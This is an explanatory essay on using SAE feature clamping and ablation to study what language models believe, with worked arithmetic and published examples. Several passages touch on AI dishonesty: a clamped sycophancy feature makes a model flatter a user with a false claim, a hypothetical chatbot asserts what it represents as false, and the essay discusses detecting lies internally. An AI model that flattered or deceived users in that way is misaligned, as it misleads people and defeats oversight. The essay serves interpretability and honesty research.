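# Clamping and ablating sparse features as evidence about what a language model believes

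## Sparse features, assertions and beliefs

Researchers can interfere with a large language model while it runs by picking out one component of its internal activity, called a feature, and either holding it at a chosen strength (clamping) or removing its contribution (ablation). They then look at what the model writes. Sometimes a claim changes. For example, a chatbot that had described a saying as an old idiom will congratulate the user on inventing it. In some cases the feature may carry what the model believes about the saying's origin. But a feature that governs politeness, wording or the part the model is playing could produce the same change, and the reply alone often won't show which kind of feature it was.

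### From text to activations

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) uses the prompt "New Orleans is in", for which a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a low one. Software produces longer text, including everything a chatbot says, by picking a likely token, appending it to the prompt and running the model again.

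A language model turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, and passes it through a long series of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small neural network processes the result. Each layer adds to the vector rather than overwriting it, and researchers call this running total the residual stream. The model predicts the next token using only the last token's vector after the last layer, so any information that affects the prediction has to reach that vector.

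A language model is first trained to predict huge amounts of existing text. People then rate its answers, and developers adjust it towards the kind that people rate highly. As Herrmann and Levinstein remark, this also makes it better at telling users what they want to hear. Neither phase of training directly rewards the model for stating what it internally treats as true.

### How a sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation

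The individual numbers in the residual stream mean little by themselves. Most work on features starts from the assumption that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of these vectors, and that the strength of the concept corresponds to how far the vector extends that way. Models also appear to represent many more concepts than the vector has dimensions, which is possible if only a few concepts are active at a time. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to pull these overlapping directions apart. It rewrites an activation vector x as

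x = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ + e

Each d is a decoder direction, a fixed vector in a dictionary that usually has far more entries than x has dimensions. Each f is a feature activation, a number that is zero or positive and depends on x. The bias b is the same for every input. The last term, e, is the error, the part of x that the rest of the sum does not reproduce.

The SAE computes each activation with an encoder. In the simplest design, fᵢ = max(0, wᵢ·x + cᵢ), where the vector wᵢ and the number cᵢ are learned in training. Training reduces both the squared length of the error and a penalty on feature activity. The penalty makes the sum sparse, because training pushes an activation toward zero if it does little to reduce the error. Some papers call the dictionary entries latents, to distinguish the learned directions from the concepts that the model may or may not have. One is *Gemma Scope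 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), which presents a set of SAEs from Google for every layer of its Gemma 3 models.

*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) gives a hypothetical example in which an SAE might split the activation at "me" in "Sally threw the ball to me" into separate features for personal pronouns, indirect objects and playing sports. With invented numbers, the vector at that token might be the bias, plus 4 times the pronoun direction, plus 2 times the indirect-object direction, plus 1 times the sports direction, plus an error term. All other features would be zero.

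Real dictionaries are much bigger. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a production model from Anthropic. The largest had about 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) leaves a good deal of a model's activation in its error term, the part it fails to reconstruct. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which researchers replaced GPT-4's activations with the reconstructions of a 16-million-feature SAE. The model then predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found that much of the error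 can be predicted from the activation itself, and that a nonlinear part of it stays constant as SAEs grow at a fixed sparsity.

The features an SAE learns also depend on the text used to train it. Sharkey and colleagues report that SAEs trained on pretraining text generally lacked good features for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat data had them. So a model could represent whether a claim is true even if no single SAE feature does. The representation might be spread over many features or lie in the SAE's reconstruction error.

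### Where a feature's label comes from

Training produces a numbered list of unnamed directions. To name one of these features, researchers run the model over a large body of text, collect the passages on which the feature is most active, and look for what they have in common. With millions of features to name, researchers usually have another language model compare the passages. *FADE* (2025) lists some pipelines that use five passages, some that use ten to twenty, and one that uses forty. Labels based only on the very top passages tend to be concise and to miss part of what activates the feature.

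The label "Golden Gate Bridge" describes what tends to be in the text when the feature is active. This is a correlation, and it doesn't show what the feature does to the output. Templeton and colleagues call the first property specificity and the second influence on behaviour. They tested specificity by having a second model grade how well about a thousand activating passages fitted each label. Testing influence on behaviour requires an intervention.

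Even the correlational evidence can mislead. Sharkey and colleagues point out that the passages that activate an arbitrarily chosen direction often have a plausible common theme. They also cite an experiment on BERT, an older language model, in which people read very different meanings into the same directions depending on which collection of texts the passages came from.

Another reason for caution applies when a feature's label names something abstract. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) analyses a simplified mathematical model of reasoning text in which a recurring word such as "wait" lies along one direction, while the reasoning itself varies across many. A sparsity penalty favours using one feature to capture the word over using dozens to capture everything else. A feature can therefore separate reasoning passages from other passages while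 tracking only the word. The same could plausibly happen with truth. True statements in a training corpus may share an encyclopaedic tone or often include dates, and a feature labelled "accurate factual claims" might respond to such surface cues, meaning properties that accompany a claim but do not determine whether it is true.

Labels can also miss a feature's effect on the model's output. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, describe a feature that is active mainly on sentences about business and competition. When they amplified it, the model's output moved towards war. Both facts are needed to understand the feature, which promotes phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". They then tested labels in bulk by amplifying a feature, amplifying two random ones, and asking a judge model which of the three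 sets of text fitted the label. For residual stream features in Gemma 2, the judge chose the right set about 49% of the time with labels based on passages that activate the feature, and about 56% with labels based on the words it promotes. Chance would be 33%.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a collection of preliminary results, describes two features from a close relative of the SAE. Both were active on "green" in similar passages, and both promoted green-related words. When researchers asked the model for the colour of grass, suppressing the first feature changed the answer from green to red, but suppressing the second did not change it. Suppressing the second did change the answer to a question about the hex code for green, so that feature seems to concern green as a number in computer code.

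The same researchers put together ten groups of similar features and asked Opus 4.7, a strong model, to rank the features in each group by how likely they were to change the answer. When Opus saw only the activating passages, the right feature's average rank was 0.457, where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. So, at least in this small sample, a label based on activating text is almost no help in telling which of several similar features matters to a given claim. Researchers have to intervene on the features to find out, which is the main reason for clamping and ablation.

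### A claim about ibuprofen

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether ibuprofen is safe, and it replies that ibuprofen is safe for most adults at the normal dose.

The reply is an assertion, meaning what the model states as true in its output. Anyone can read this string of tokens.

A language model's activations represent information, such as that ibuprofen is a painkiller, that pharmacies sell it without a prescription, and that it can irritate the stomach. But a model can represent a claim without treating it as true. If a user pastes in a forum post claiming that ibuprofen causes blindness, the activations will represent that claim too, and perhaps something about who made it.

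To believe that ibuprofen is safe, rather than only assert it, a chatbot must have an internal state that represents ibuprofen as safe and guides what it says, infers and does. If it has such a state, it should also be willing to suggest ibuprofen for a sore back, and it should not consider a shop reckless for selling it. Herrmann and Levinstein give a similar account. A model would need a mechanism that internally tags a sentence as true or false, or assigns it a level of confidence, and would need to use that tag along with other information to work out its output. They also set formal criteria for when a representation counts as a belief.

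Herrmann and Levinstein argue that a language model trained only to predict sequences could still have beliefs, because tracking the truth could help it predict well. Similarly, evolution selected humans for reproductive success, and humans track the truth in many domains because doing so helped them reproduce. Some researchers think the search for beliefs is misguided because a model only predicts sequences, but Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what a system was trained to achieve with how it achieves it. Their argument shows only that models could have beliefs, and they acknowledge that models may have nothing that meets their criteria.

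Now suppose a researcher clamps a feature that responds to the language of warning leaflets, and the chatbot writes that ibuprofen is not safe and that the user should see a doctor first. With the clamp still on, the researcher asks for the maximum daily dose on the packet and gets the same figure as before. The chatbot also still picks ibuprofen when asked which of three painkillers to pack for a healthy friend. The clamp has reversed the chatbot's assertion, but the model still has the information and, on this evidence, whatever state guides its choices about the drug. A prompt that cast the chatbot as a lawyer who never gives medical reassurance could have had the same effect without any clamping.

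This is possible because what a model writes depends on its aims as well as its beliefs. Accurate beliefs about ibuprofen would help both a model that aims to inform people and one that aims to deceive them, but the two would write opposite things.

### What a flipped claim leaves open

If clamping a feature flips a model's claim, the experiment shows at least that the feature affects the claim under those conditions. It doesn't by itself show whether the feature carries the model's belief, and published examples are harder to interpret on this point than they first seem.

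In the opening example, from Templeton and colleagues, a user told Claude 3 Sonnet that they had just come up with the saying "Stop and smell the roses". Normally the model answered that the phrase was a well-known idiom going back to at least the 1800s. With a feature for sycophantic praise clamped to five times its maximum, it praised the user's brilliant new saying and called them an unmatched genius. The clamp reversed a factual claim about the phrase's origin, but hardly anyone would say that this feature stores the history of idioms. More likely the model still represented the phrase as old and flattered the user anyway, though we can't rule out from the reply that the clamp also disrupted its recall of the fact.

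In a second, more suggestive example from the same work, the researchers gave the model a short program that multiplies 1 by 2 and asked for the output. With an addition feature clamped to five times its maximum, the model answered 3 and explained that the function returns the sum of its inputs. Templeton and colleagues write that the clamp "tricked" the model into believing that it had been asked to do an addition. The wrong answer and the explanation are consistent, as one would expect if the model's reading of the program had changed. But the model writes one token at a time, and the 3 was already in the text it was continuing when it wrote the explanation, so the explanation is not independent evidence. A better test would ask a different question about the same program in a fresh conversation, with the same clamp in place.

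The uncertainty matters because honesty is usually defined in terms of belief. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measures a language model's honesty by comparing its statements with its beliefs, and separately measures its accuracy by comparing those beliefs with the facts. The chatbot is inaccurate if it calls ibuprofen dangerous because it has the pharmacology wrong. If it represents the drug as safe but still calls it dangerous, it is dishonest, and more medical training data would not obviously help. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that honesty is "operationally undefined" where researchers cannot tell what a model takes to be true.

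Researchers who need to decide now whether a model believes a statement use proxy criteria. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of methods for detecting deception, acknowledges that it is hard to say in general whether a model believes something. Under one of its working rules, a model counts as believing a statement if it did well in training on text that it could only have predicted by internalising that statement. This rule works when the training history is known and the model needed the statement to predict the text, but nobody can show this for most of what a deployed model asserts.

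An internal test would be very useful in those cases. Herrmann and Levinstein describe a model that interviews job candidates and justifies its recommendations. An employer would want to know whether the model had actually based its decision on race or gender. If a feature carried the model's belief about a candidate, an auditor could compare it with the stated reasons. But an auditor who picks the wrong feature may be worse off than one with no tool. A lie detector built on a praise feature would flag warm, truthful references for good candidates and miss falsehoods told in a neutral tone.

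## How clamping and ablation work and what each one tests

### The arithmetic of a clamp

A clamp changes one number in the SAE's sum and leaves everything else as it was. Write aⱼ for the activation of feature j at the current token (fⱼ in the notation used earlier) and dⱼ for its decoder direction. The residual stream vector is

x = aⱼdⱼ + r

where r is everything else: the bias, the other features and the SAE's error term. The clamp swaps aⱼ for a chosen value c and leaves r alone:

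x′ = cdⱼ + r

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives the size of the push:

x′ = x + (c − aⱼ)dⱼ

The later layers then run on x′ exactly as they would have run on x.

Suppose dⱼ has length 1, x has length 100, and the researcher clamps the feature's activation from 3 to 30. The clamp moves x by 27, a little over a quarter of its length. How far x turns depends on its original component along dⱼ. If that component is 5 (3 from this feature and 2 from other features that point partly the same way), the new vector has length 105 and points about 15 degrees away from x.

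Templeton and colleagues give clamp values as multiples of the highest activation the feature reached on the SAE's training data. If that maximum is 6, clamping to five times the maximum sets the feature to 30, which no training text produced. They usually had to clamp outside the observed range to get interesting results, and mostly tried values between −10 and 10 times the maximum. Near 100 times, the model typically produced nonsense, such as repeating one token endlessly. They suspect clamps have to be so large because related features normally activate together, and a clamp changes only one of them.

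If the error term makes up a fifth of the squared length of x, it is a vector of length 45, so dropping it would disturb the model more than the clamp does. Templeton and colleagues kept it. Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, fed the model the edited reconstruction without the error, so the effects they measured combine the edit with the SAE's reconstruction error. They also set the feature to a multiple of the largest activation that any feature had on that token, because a fixed value can have very different effects on different tokens and prompts. Clamping to "five times" may therefore be a much larger change in one experiment than in another.

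### Adding, ablating and projecting

Several other interventions move the activation along the same line by different amounts.

| Intervention | Result | Movement along dⱼ in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Clamp to 30 | x + (c − aⱼ)dⱼ | +27 |
| Additive steering with strength 27 | x + αdⱼ | +27, and the same on every other token |
| Zero ablation | x − aⱼdⱼ | −3 |
| Mean ablation, if the feature's average is 1 | x + (mⱼ − aⱼ)dⱼ | −2 |
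| Projecting the direction out | x − (x·dⱼ)dⱼ | −5 |
| Removing the direction from the weights | W − dⱼdⱼᵀW, for every matrix W that writes to the residual stream | These matrices no longer write anything along dⱼ |

Additive steering adds the same amount of a feature at every token, whereas a clamp sets the feature to the same value at every token. A clamp to 30 therefore adds 30 where the feature was inactive and only 5 where its activation was already 25. Clamping also removes the feature's variation from token to token, which steering preserves.

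Researchers can also steer a model without an SAE by taking the average activation on a few texts that show a concept, subtracting the average on texts that lack it, and adding the difference to the model's activations. Templeton and colleagues tried this in seven cases where clamping a feature had worked. It did about as well in two and gave no useful control in the other five, though choosing cases where clamping had already succeeded favors clamping. In tests on four models, Bhalla and colleagues found that SAE interventions did worse than some simpler methods, and that interventions on activations often made the text less coherent than a plain prompt did. Both studies tested control, and a feature could carry information that the model uses even if it works poorly for steering.

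Zero ablation is a clamp with c = 0. Mean ablation sets the feature to its average over a set of prompts, which is often a fairer test. If a feature is active on every question about capital cities, zero is an unusual value for such a question, and the model may give a worse answer because its internal state is unusual. Using the average keeps the information that the question is about capitals and removes only what varies between questions. Resample ablation uses the feature's value from another prompt.

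Projection removes the whole component along dⱼ, including the 2 units that came from other features. Editing the weights has the broadest effect, because it applies at every layer, at every token and in every conversation. If the model still makes a claim after zero ablation but not after the weight edit, the feature in that one layer may have been only part of what produced the claim.

The clamp in the example moves the vector nine times as far as zero ablation does, so clamping a feature can change the model's answer dramatically even if ablating it hardly changes the answer.

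### Layer and token position

An intervention in one layer can only affect what the model computes afterwards. Templeton and colleagues worked in the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, expecting to find abstract features there. For some prompts, their ablations found only features for the input words or the next output word. They suspect that in those cases the model did the interesting computation before or after the middle layer.

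The choice of token positions matters because attention copies information between tokens. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, ran a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on a film review in which both an adjective and a verb conveyed the sentiment. They replaced activations in an early layer with those from a review of the opposite sentiment. Replacing the activations at either word alone shifted the model's output about half as far as replacing the whole layer, since the other word still conveyed the original sentiment. Ablating a feature at a single token can fail for the same reason.

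Templeton and colleagues applied their clamps at every token, including the tokens of the reply as the model wrote it. This makes the results harder to interpret, because a clamp can change how the model interprets the question and also push it directly towards certain words during the reply. A researcher could narrow down the cause by clamping only the question's tokens.

### Sufficiency and necessity

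*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) applies the standard causal inference notation for interventions to language models. The expression do(aⱼ = c) means that the researcher sets aⱼ to c, whatever value the model would have computed. This notation makes it easy to state two different claims about a feature.

The feature is causally sufficient for a claim if do(aⱼ = c) makes the model produce the claim on prompts where it otherwise would not. The natural test is to switch the feature on for prompts where it was inactive. If the feature was already active, it may have been contributing to the answer, and the clamp tests only whether increasing its activation changes that answer.

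The feature is causally necessary if do(aⱼ = 0) makes the claim disappear on prompts where the model does make it. If aⱼ is already 0, zero ablation leaves x′ equal to x, so the output cannot change. A claim that "survived ablation" is therefore evidence against necessity only if the feature was active on those prompts. Clamping aⱼ to a negative value is not ablation, because it pushes the model in the opposite direction, with an activation that a standard SAE encoder never outputs.

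A feature can be sufficient for an output without being necessary for it, and vice versa. A feature for the language of warning leaflets might be sufficient to make a chatbot call ibuprofen unsafe, but not necessary, because a forum post in the prompt could lead to the same answer without the feature. A feature that helps the model recognise questions might be necessary for almost every answer the model gives but not sufficient for any of them. Both properties hold only for the prompts, layer, token positions and strength that the researcher tried.

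Researchers can put similar questions to groups of features. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, looked for the features that a model uses to make a verb agree with its subject, as in "The parents" followed by "are". For a candidate feature a, they measured

m(x | do(a = a′)) − m(x)

where m is the model's preference for one verb form over the other, x is a prompt such as "The teacher", and a′ is the value that the feature takes on "The teachers". They collected the features with large effects into a circuit C, and scored it by its faithfulness:

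(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m(M) is the whole model's score, m(∅) is the score with everything at its average value, and m(C) is the score with only the circuit left intact. If these are 4, 0 and 3, the circuit accounts for three quarters of the behaviour. This tests whether the circuit is sufficient. It is a gentler intervention than clamping because the circuit's features keep their natural values. To test whether the circuit is necessary, the researchers ablated it and kept the rest.

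A node is a feature or an SAE error term at a particular token. About 100 nodes explained most of the performance on verb agreement in Pythia-70M, a very small model, and about 500 did so in Gemma-2-2B. When individual neurons replaced features, explaining even half the performance took about 1,500 nodes in Pythia-70M and 50,000 in Gemma-2-2B. Ablating a few features destroyed the ability, even with all the SAE errors left in place. The evidence that these nodes are sufficient is weaker, because Marks and colleagues left the earliest part of each circuit out of the test, and because removing the error terms in the residual stream severely disrupted the model. Some of what the model needs for verb agreement is evidently in the part of the activation that the SAE fails to explain.

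### Three clamps and what they earn

Researchers had long edited activations to test causal claims, but Templeton and colleagues clamped SAE features in a production model, and their examples are still the best known. In three of them, they switched on a feature that had been inactive, so these examples test sufficiency. Each could be read as the model coming to believe something false.

Clamping the addition feature made the model answer 3 for a program that multiplies 1 by 2. On ordinary code, the feature is active on the name of a function that adds, and inactive on the same name when the function multiplies. It is also active on a function that contains no addition but calls another function that adds, so it tracks what the program does and not just the plus sign. When the model worked through code that did involve addition, the feature was among the ten with the strongest estimated effect.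 It is therefore reasonable to say that the clamp made the model process the multiplication as an addition. To call this a belief about the program, we would still need to see the error spread to other questions, and the feature might also have pushed the model directly towards "sum" and "3" during the reply.

The code-error feature is active on a misspelled variable in Python, C and Scheme, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. It is also active on division by zero and invalid inputs. Templeton and colleagues gave the model a transcript of a Python session with a correct function for adding two numbers, and set the feature to three times its maximum. The model continued the transcript with an error message for adding two integers, which is a valid operation in Python. When they put a real typo in the code and set the feature to −5 times its maximum, the model predicted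 the answer 3, as if the typo were not there.

The claim that "the model believes the code is broken" is less secure here, because the model was predicting what a Python interpreter would print next, not giving its own opinion of the code. The feature might represent a fault in the code or just promote the text of error messages, and either explanation fits both results. Another result favours the first explanation. With the negative clamp and an extra input marker at the end of the transcript, the model rewrote the function without the typo, and it's hard to see why suppressing error messages would repair a variable name. But this is a single example, and Templeton and colleagues warn that it depended on the details of the prompt.

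Clamping the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its maximum activation made the model identify itself as the bridge. This is very little evidence that the model believed it was the bridge. The feature is active on mentions of the bridge in many languages and on pictures of it, none of which concern who is speaking. A simpler explanation is that the clamp put the bridge into the model's representation of every token, making it the most likely completion of any phrase, including "I am".

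*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critical blog post, adds that the label fits only the strongest activations. At its median activation, the feature responds to text unrelated to the bridge, and the post estimates from a graph that fewer than a tenth of activations are strong enough for the label to fit. Templeton and colleagues in effect answer this by noting that the strongest activations have the most influence on the model's behaviour. But clamping the feature to ten times its maximum tests it beyond even that range, so it reveals little about what the feature does on the ordinary text where it is weakly active.

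### Ablating the way to Sacramento

The best example of ablation from Templeton and colleagues uses the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is", which Claude 3 Sonnet correctly continues with "Sacramento". A model scores every possible token before choosing one, and the researchers measured how far Sacramento's score exceeded that of Albany, the most likely wrong capital. They then set each active feature to zero, one feature and one token at a time, and measured how much the gap changed.

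The five features with the largest ablation effects were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers, the team he played for. A person would go through the same steps. Despite their large effects, the Lakers feature was only the 70th most active on the prompt, the California feature 97th and the Los Angeles feature 162nd. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest ablation effects. A researcher who ablated only the most active features would have missed most of these steps.

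Running the model once for every ablation is slow, so researchers often estimate the effects first. The estimate, called an attribution, is aⱼ(dⱼ·g). Here g is the gradient of the score gap, which points in the direction in which a small change to x would increase the gap fastest. Eight of the ten features with the strongest attributions were also in the top ten by ablation effect. Across this prompt and one other, ablation effects had a correlation of about 0.81 with attributions and only 0.12 with activations.

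Templeton and colleagues then asked for the biggest rival of the team Bryant played for, to which the answer is Boston. The Bryant and Lakers features still had the largest effects, but the California and Los Angeles features now had little effect. This is better evidence about what the model treats as true than any of the three clamps, because the features were active without anyone switching them on and each one affected the answer to the question it was relevant to. If the model has an internal state that represents Bryant's team as Californian, that state should affect its answer about the state capital but not its answer about the rival, which is roughly what they found.

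The result shows that the features contributed to the answer, but not that each one was necessary, because the gap between two scores can change while the model still answers "Sacramento". Templeton and colleagues also call the example somewhat cherry-picked. When they used a different wrong answer for comparison, the top features sometimes concerned trivia questions or geography in general, and on some other prompts they found no interesting intermediate steps.

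### When an ablation changes nothing

Even when a model still makes a claim after a feature is removed, the claim had often depended on that feature.

Ablating a feature that the model uses may not change its output, and the simplest reason is redundancy. Suppose the model makes a claim whenever the activations of two features add up to more than 3, and both are at 4. Removing either one leaves 4, so each feature looks irrelevant. Only removing both shows that the claim depends on them. The same thing happens when an SAE splits a concept over several features. If five features each contribute 4 and the claim requires a total of 10, ablating one lowers the total from 20 to 16 and the model still makes the claim. Part of the concept may also be in the SAE's error term, which ablating features doesn't change.

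Models also compensate for damage, which researchers call self-repair. They first saw it in GPT-2 Small, on unfinished sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". A few attention heads (the separate units that make up an attention layer) copy the name "Mary" to the end of the sentence. When researchers ablate these heads, later heads change their output in ways that partly make up for the ablation. *Copy Suppression* (2023) traces 39% of this repair to two heads that normally lower the score of a name that earlier layers already predict. Without the copying heads, the earlier layers predict "Mary" less strongly, so these two heads lower its score by less.

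McGrath and colleagues found something similar for facts in a model with 7 billion parameters. They compared how much an attention layer adds directly to the top answer's score with how much that score falls when they replaced the layer's output with its output from another prompt. On most prompts and layers, the fall was smaller than the direct contribution. One would expect it to be at least as large, because ablation can also break whatever depends on the layer. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more. Some later layers that usually lower the top answer's score also lowered it less.

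*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) extended the finding to single attention heads, several families of models and ordinary text. If a head adds 0.5 to the score of the right word and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has repaired 0.3. The amount of repair varied a lot between tokens, and sometimes the model did better without the head. Possibly 30% of the repair came from normalisation, the step that rescales the residual vector before the model computes its scores. Removing a component usually shortens the vector, so the rescaling enlarges what is left.

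All of this work concerns heads and whole layers, so the amount of self-repair for an SAE feature could be quite different. The part due to normalisation is probably tiny for a single feature, since removing the feature in the worked example shortens a vector of length 100 by only about 0.1. But a feature in the middle layer has half the model after it, and those later layers could make up for its loss in the other ways that McGrath and colleagues and Rushing and Nanda describe. A large ablation effect is therefore much more informative than a null result.

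### When a clamp works through an unused pathway

A clamp can mislead in the opposite way, by producing a claim through a pathway the model doesn't ordinarily use. Suppose a neuron in a later layer computes max(0, aⱼ − 10), where aⱼ is the feature's activation, and promotes the word "dangerous". On real text aⱼ never exceeds 6, so the neuron always outputs 0. Clamping the feature to 30 makes the neuron output 20, and the model starts calling things dangerous. The feature is sufficient for the claim at that strength, but this pathway plays no part in what the model ordinarily says about danger.

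Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, found a subtler version in activation patching, where researchers copy part of an activation from one prompt into another. Patching from prompt A into prompt B along a direction v of length 1 gives

x′ = x_B + (v·x_A − v·x_B)v

Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 on prompt A and −1 on prompt B, but no later layer reads it. The second is 0 on both prompts, but later layers would respond if it changed. A direction v that points equally along both coordinates distinguishes the prompts because it includes the first, and patching along v can alter the output because it includes the second. Replacing B's component along v with A's moves B from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). The output changes as if the researcher had copied a variable that the model uses to tell A from B, although the model uses neither coordinate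 for that.

Makelov and colleagues also showed that such a patch is roughly equivalent to a small edit of the model's weights. This may explain an earlier finding that editing a layer can make a model state a new fact even when that layer doesn't seem to store the old one. Changing what a model says about the Eiffel Tower is therefore weak evidence about where, or whether, the model stores a belief about it. Makelov and colleagues think the residual stream, where most of the features discussed here come from, is less prone to the problem than the hidden activations inside a layer.

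Makelov and colleagues called the phenomenon an interpretability illusion. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) rejects the name, mainly because the test for an illusion also rules out good explanations. In a toy network that copies its input through a single hidden unit, 80% of that unit's effect counts as an illusion by that test, even though the unit does the copying. Wu and colleagues also doubted the evidence from real models. On sentences like the one about Mary and John, the suspect directions produced the intended answer at most 4.2% of the time, which they read as a failure to find anything. They would regard any real cases as discoveries about how the network is built.

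They are probably right that the test is too broad. But whether the pathway operates on ordinary inputs matters more here than the dispute over the word. A belief has to guide what the model says, and a pathway can't do that if it is active only when a researcher intervenes.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that common interventions regularly push activations away from their natural distribution, and that even an unedited SAE reconstruction does so. Often this is harmless, because later layers ignore the difference. In a small network they built by hand, though, the same push changed the decision on two inputs by different means that could not be told apart from the output. On one input it worked through a unit the network ordinarily uses for that decision, and on the other it worked only through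 a unit that was silent on every natural input.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted such silent pathways in four language models so that they knew which interventions relied on them. They could not reliably identify these interventions by measuring how far each one moved the activation from natural activations. On a task about "he" and "she", some of these measures did worse than chance. They got better results by holding the later neurons within their ranges on ordinary text and checking how much of the shift to the new answer remained. This test worked well unless every neuron in the hidden pathway stayed within its normal range, when no version of it was reliable.

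In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B the figure was about 30% for one kind of intervention on verb agreement, in which Liu and Chen trained a direction to change the answer while keeping it away from the directions that the model mainly uses. None of their interventions was an SAE clamp. SAEs aren't trained to change the model's output, so their directions should be less likely to work through a hidden pathway than directions trained to do so. But clamps at five or ten times a feature's maximum go well beyond natural values, so the low figures for GPT-2 and Pythia may not apply to them.

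A bigger effect is also not necessarily better evidence. Tanyel and Ayvaz compared the effects of learned directions with the effect of replacing the model's whole input. In the film review example, one direction in the model's last state moved the verdict three times as far as switching to the opposite review did. To a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposing effect. Most of the excess disappeared when they trained the direction to match the effect of switching reviews instead of maximizing its effect.

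The same comparison would work for a clamp. In the addition example, a researcher could replace the multiplication program with a real addition program and measure how much the score of "3" rises relative to "2". If the clamp raises it four times as much as the replacement does, the model is no longer responding as it does to a real addition program, and the wrong answer is weaker evidence about what the model believed the program did.

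## Rival explanations of a changed claim and tests that separate them

Even if a clamp works through a pathway that the model ordinarily uses, the researcher still has to find out what the feature carries. If clamping a feature makes a chatbot call ibuprofen unsafe, the feature could carry any of the following:

- information about the drug, so that the model represents ibuprofen as unsafe and reports this
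- a topic or vocabulary, such as side effects or the wording of warning leaflets, which makes "unsafe" a likely word
- acquiescence, meaning a tendency to agree whatever the question says, or a preference for an answer format, such as starting with "Yes" or picking option A
- willingness to answer truthfully, or a role, such as a lawyer who never gives medical reassurance
- a choice of source, so that the model repeats an alarming forum post in the prompt instead of using what it learned in training

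The clamp may also simply damage the model until it answers badly, which calls for different controls.

These explanations predict different results when the researcher keeps the clamp on and changes the question. In the table, p is the claim the clamp produces, and the last row assumes the prompt contains a document asserting p.

| Test | Information about p | Topic or vocabulary | Acquiescence or format | Truthfulness or role | Choice of source |
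|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask "Is p false?" | Fewer "yes" answers | Depends on the words in the question | More "yes" answers | Fewer "yes" answers | Fewer "yes" answers |
| Reverse the answer options | Choice follows p | Choice follows the favoured word | Choice sticks to one word, letter or position | Choice follows p | Choice follows p |
| Ask for a free-form answer | Asserts p | Uses the vocabulary, may not assert p | Claim returns to normal | Asserts p | Asserts p |
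| Paraphrase or translate | Effect remains | Effect of a word fades, effect of a topic remains | Effect remains if the format does | Effect remains | Effect remains |
| Put cue words in unrelated text | Feature stays inactive | Feature becomes active | Feature stays inactive | Feature stays inactive | Feature stays inactive |
| Ask about unrelated claims | No change | Answers drift to the topic | More "yes" answers | Many claims change | Claims change only if prompt and memory disagree |
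| Reverse what the document says | Still asserts p | Little change | Little change | Still asserts p | Claim reverses too |

Real features can carry a mixture, so results will often be less clear than the table suggests. No single test is enough to separate the explanations. Asking whether p is false exposes acquiescence, but it doesn't distinguish a feature that carries information about p from one for truthfulness or for the choice of source. Researchers also need to test unrelated claims and a document that contradicts p.

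### Asking the question both ways

Suppose a chatbot rarely commits either way on whether ibuprofen lowers the risk of Parkinson's disease. It says yes 10% of the time when asked "Is this claim true?" and equally often when asked "Is this claim false?" Clamping a feature raises the first rate to 90%, which on its own suggests a new belief. If the second rate also rises to 90%, acquiescence, a tendency to say yes whatever the question, is the better explanation, because the chatbot now endorses both the claim and its denial.

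Most real results will fall somewhere between a pure change of view and a pure push towards "yes". If the clamp moves the answer towards p by an amount c and towards "yes" by an amount a, the changes in the two rates are

Δ(true) = a + c and Δ(false) = a − c

which gives

c = (Δ(true) − Δ(false)) / 2 and a = (Δ(true) + Δ(false)) / 2

In the example, both changes are 80 points, so c is 0 and a is 80. If "yes" to "Is p false?" had instead fallen from 90% to 70%, c would be 50 and a would be 30.

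Percentage-point changes mislead when a rate starts near its limit. Suppose the chatbot firmly rejects p, saying yes to "Is p true?" 10% of the time and to "Is p false?" 90% of the time. A clamp that only makes the word "yes" more likely might raise the first rate by 80 points, but it can raise the second by at most 10. The formula would then wrongly give a shift of about 35 points towards p. Log-odds, ln(rate / (1 − rate)), avoid this error. A rise from 10% to 90% is 4.4 in log-odds, and so is a rise from 90% to 99.9%, so c is zero.

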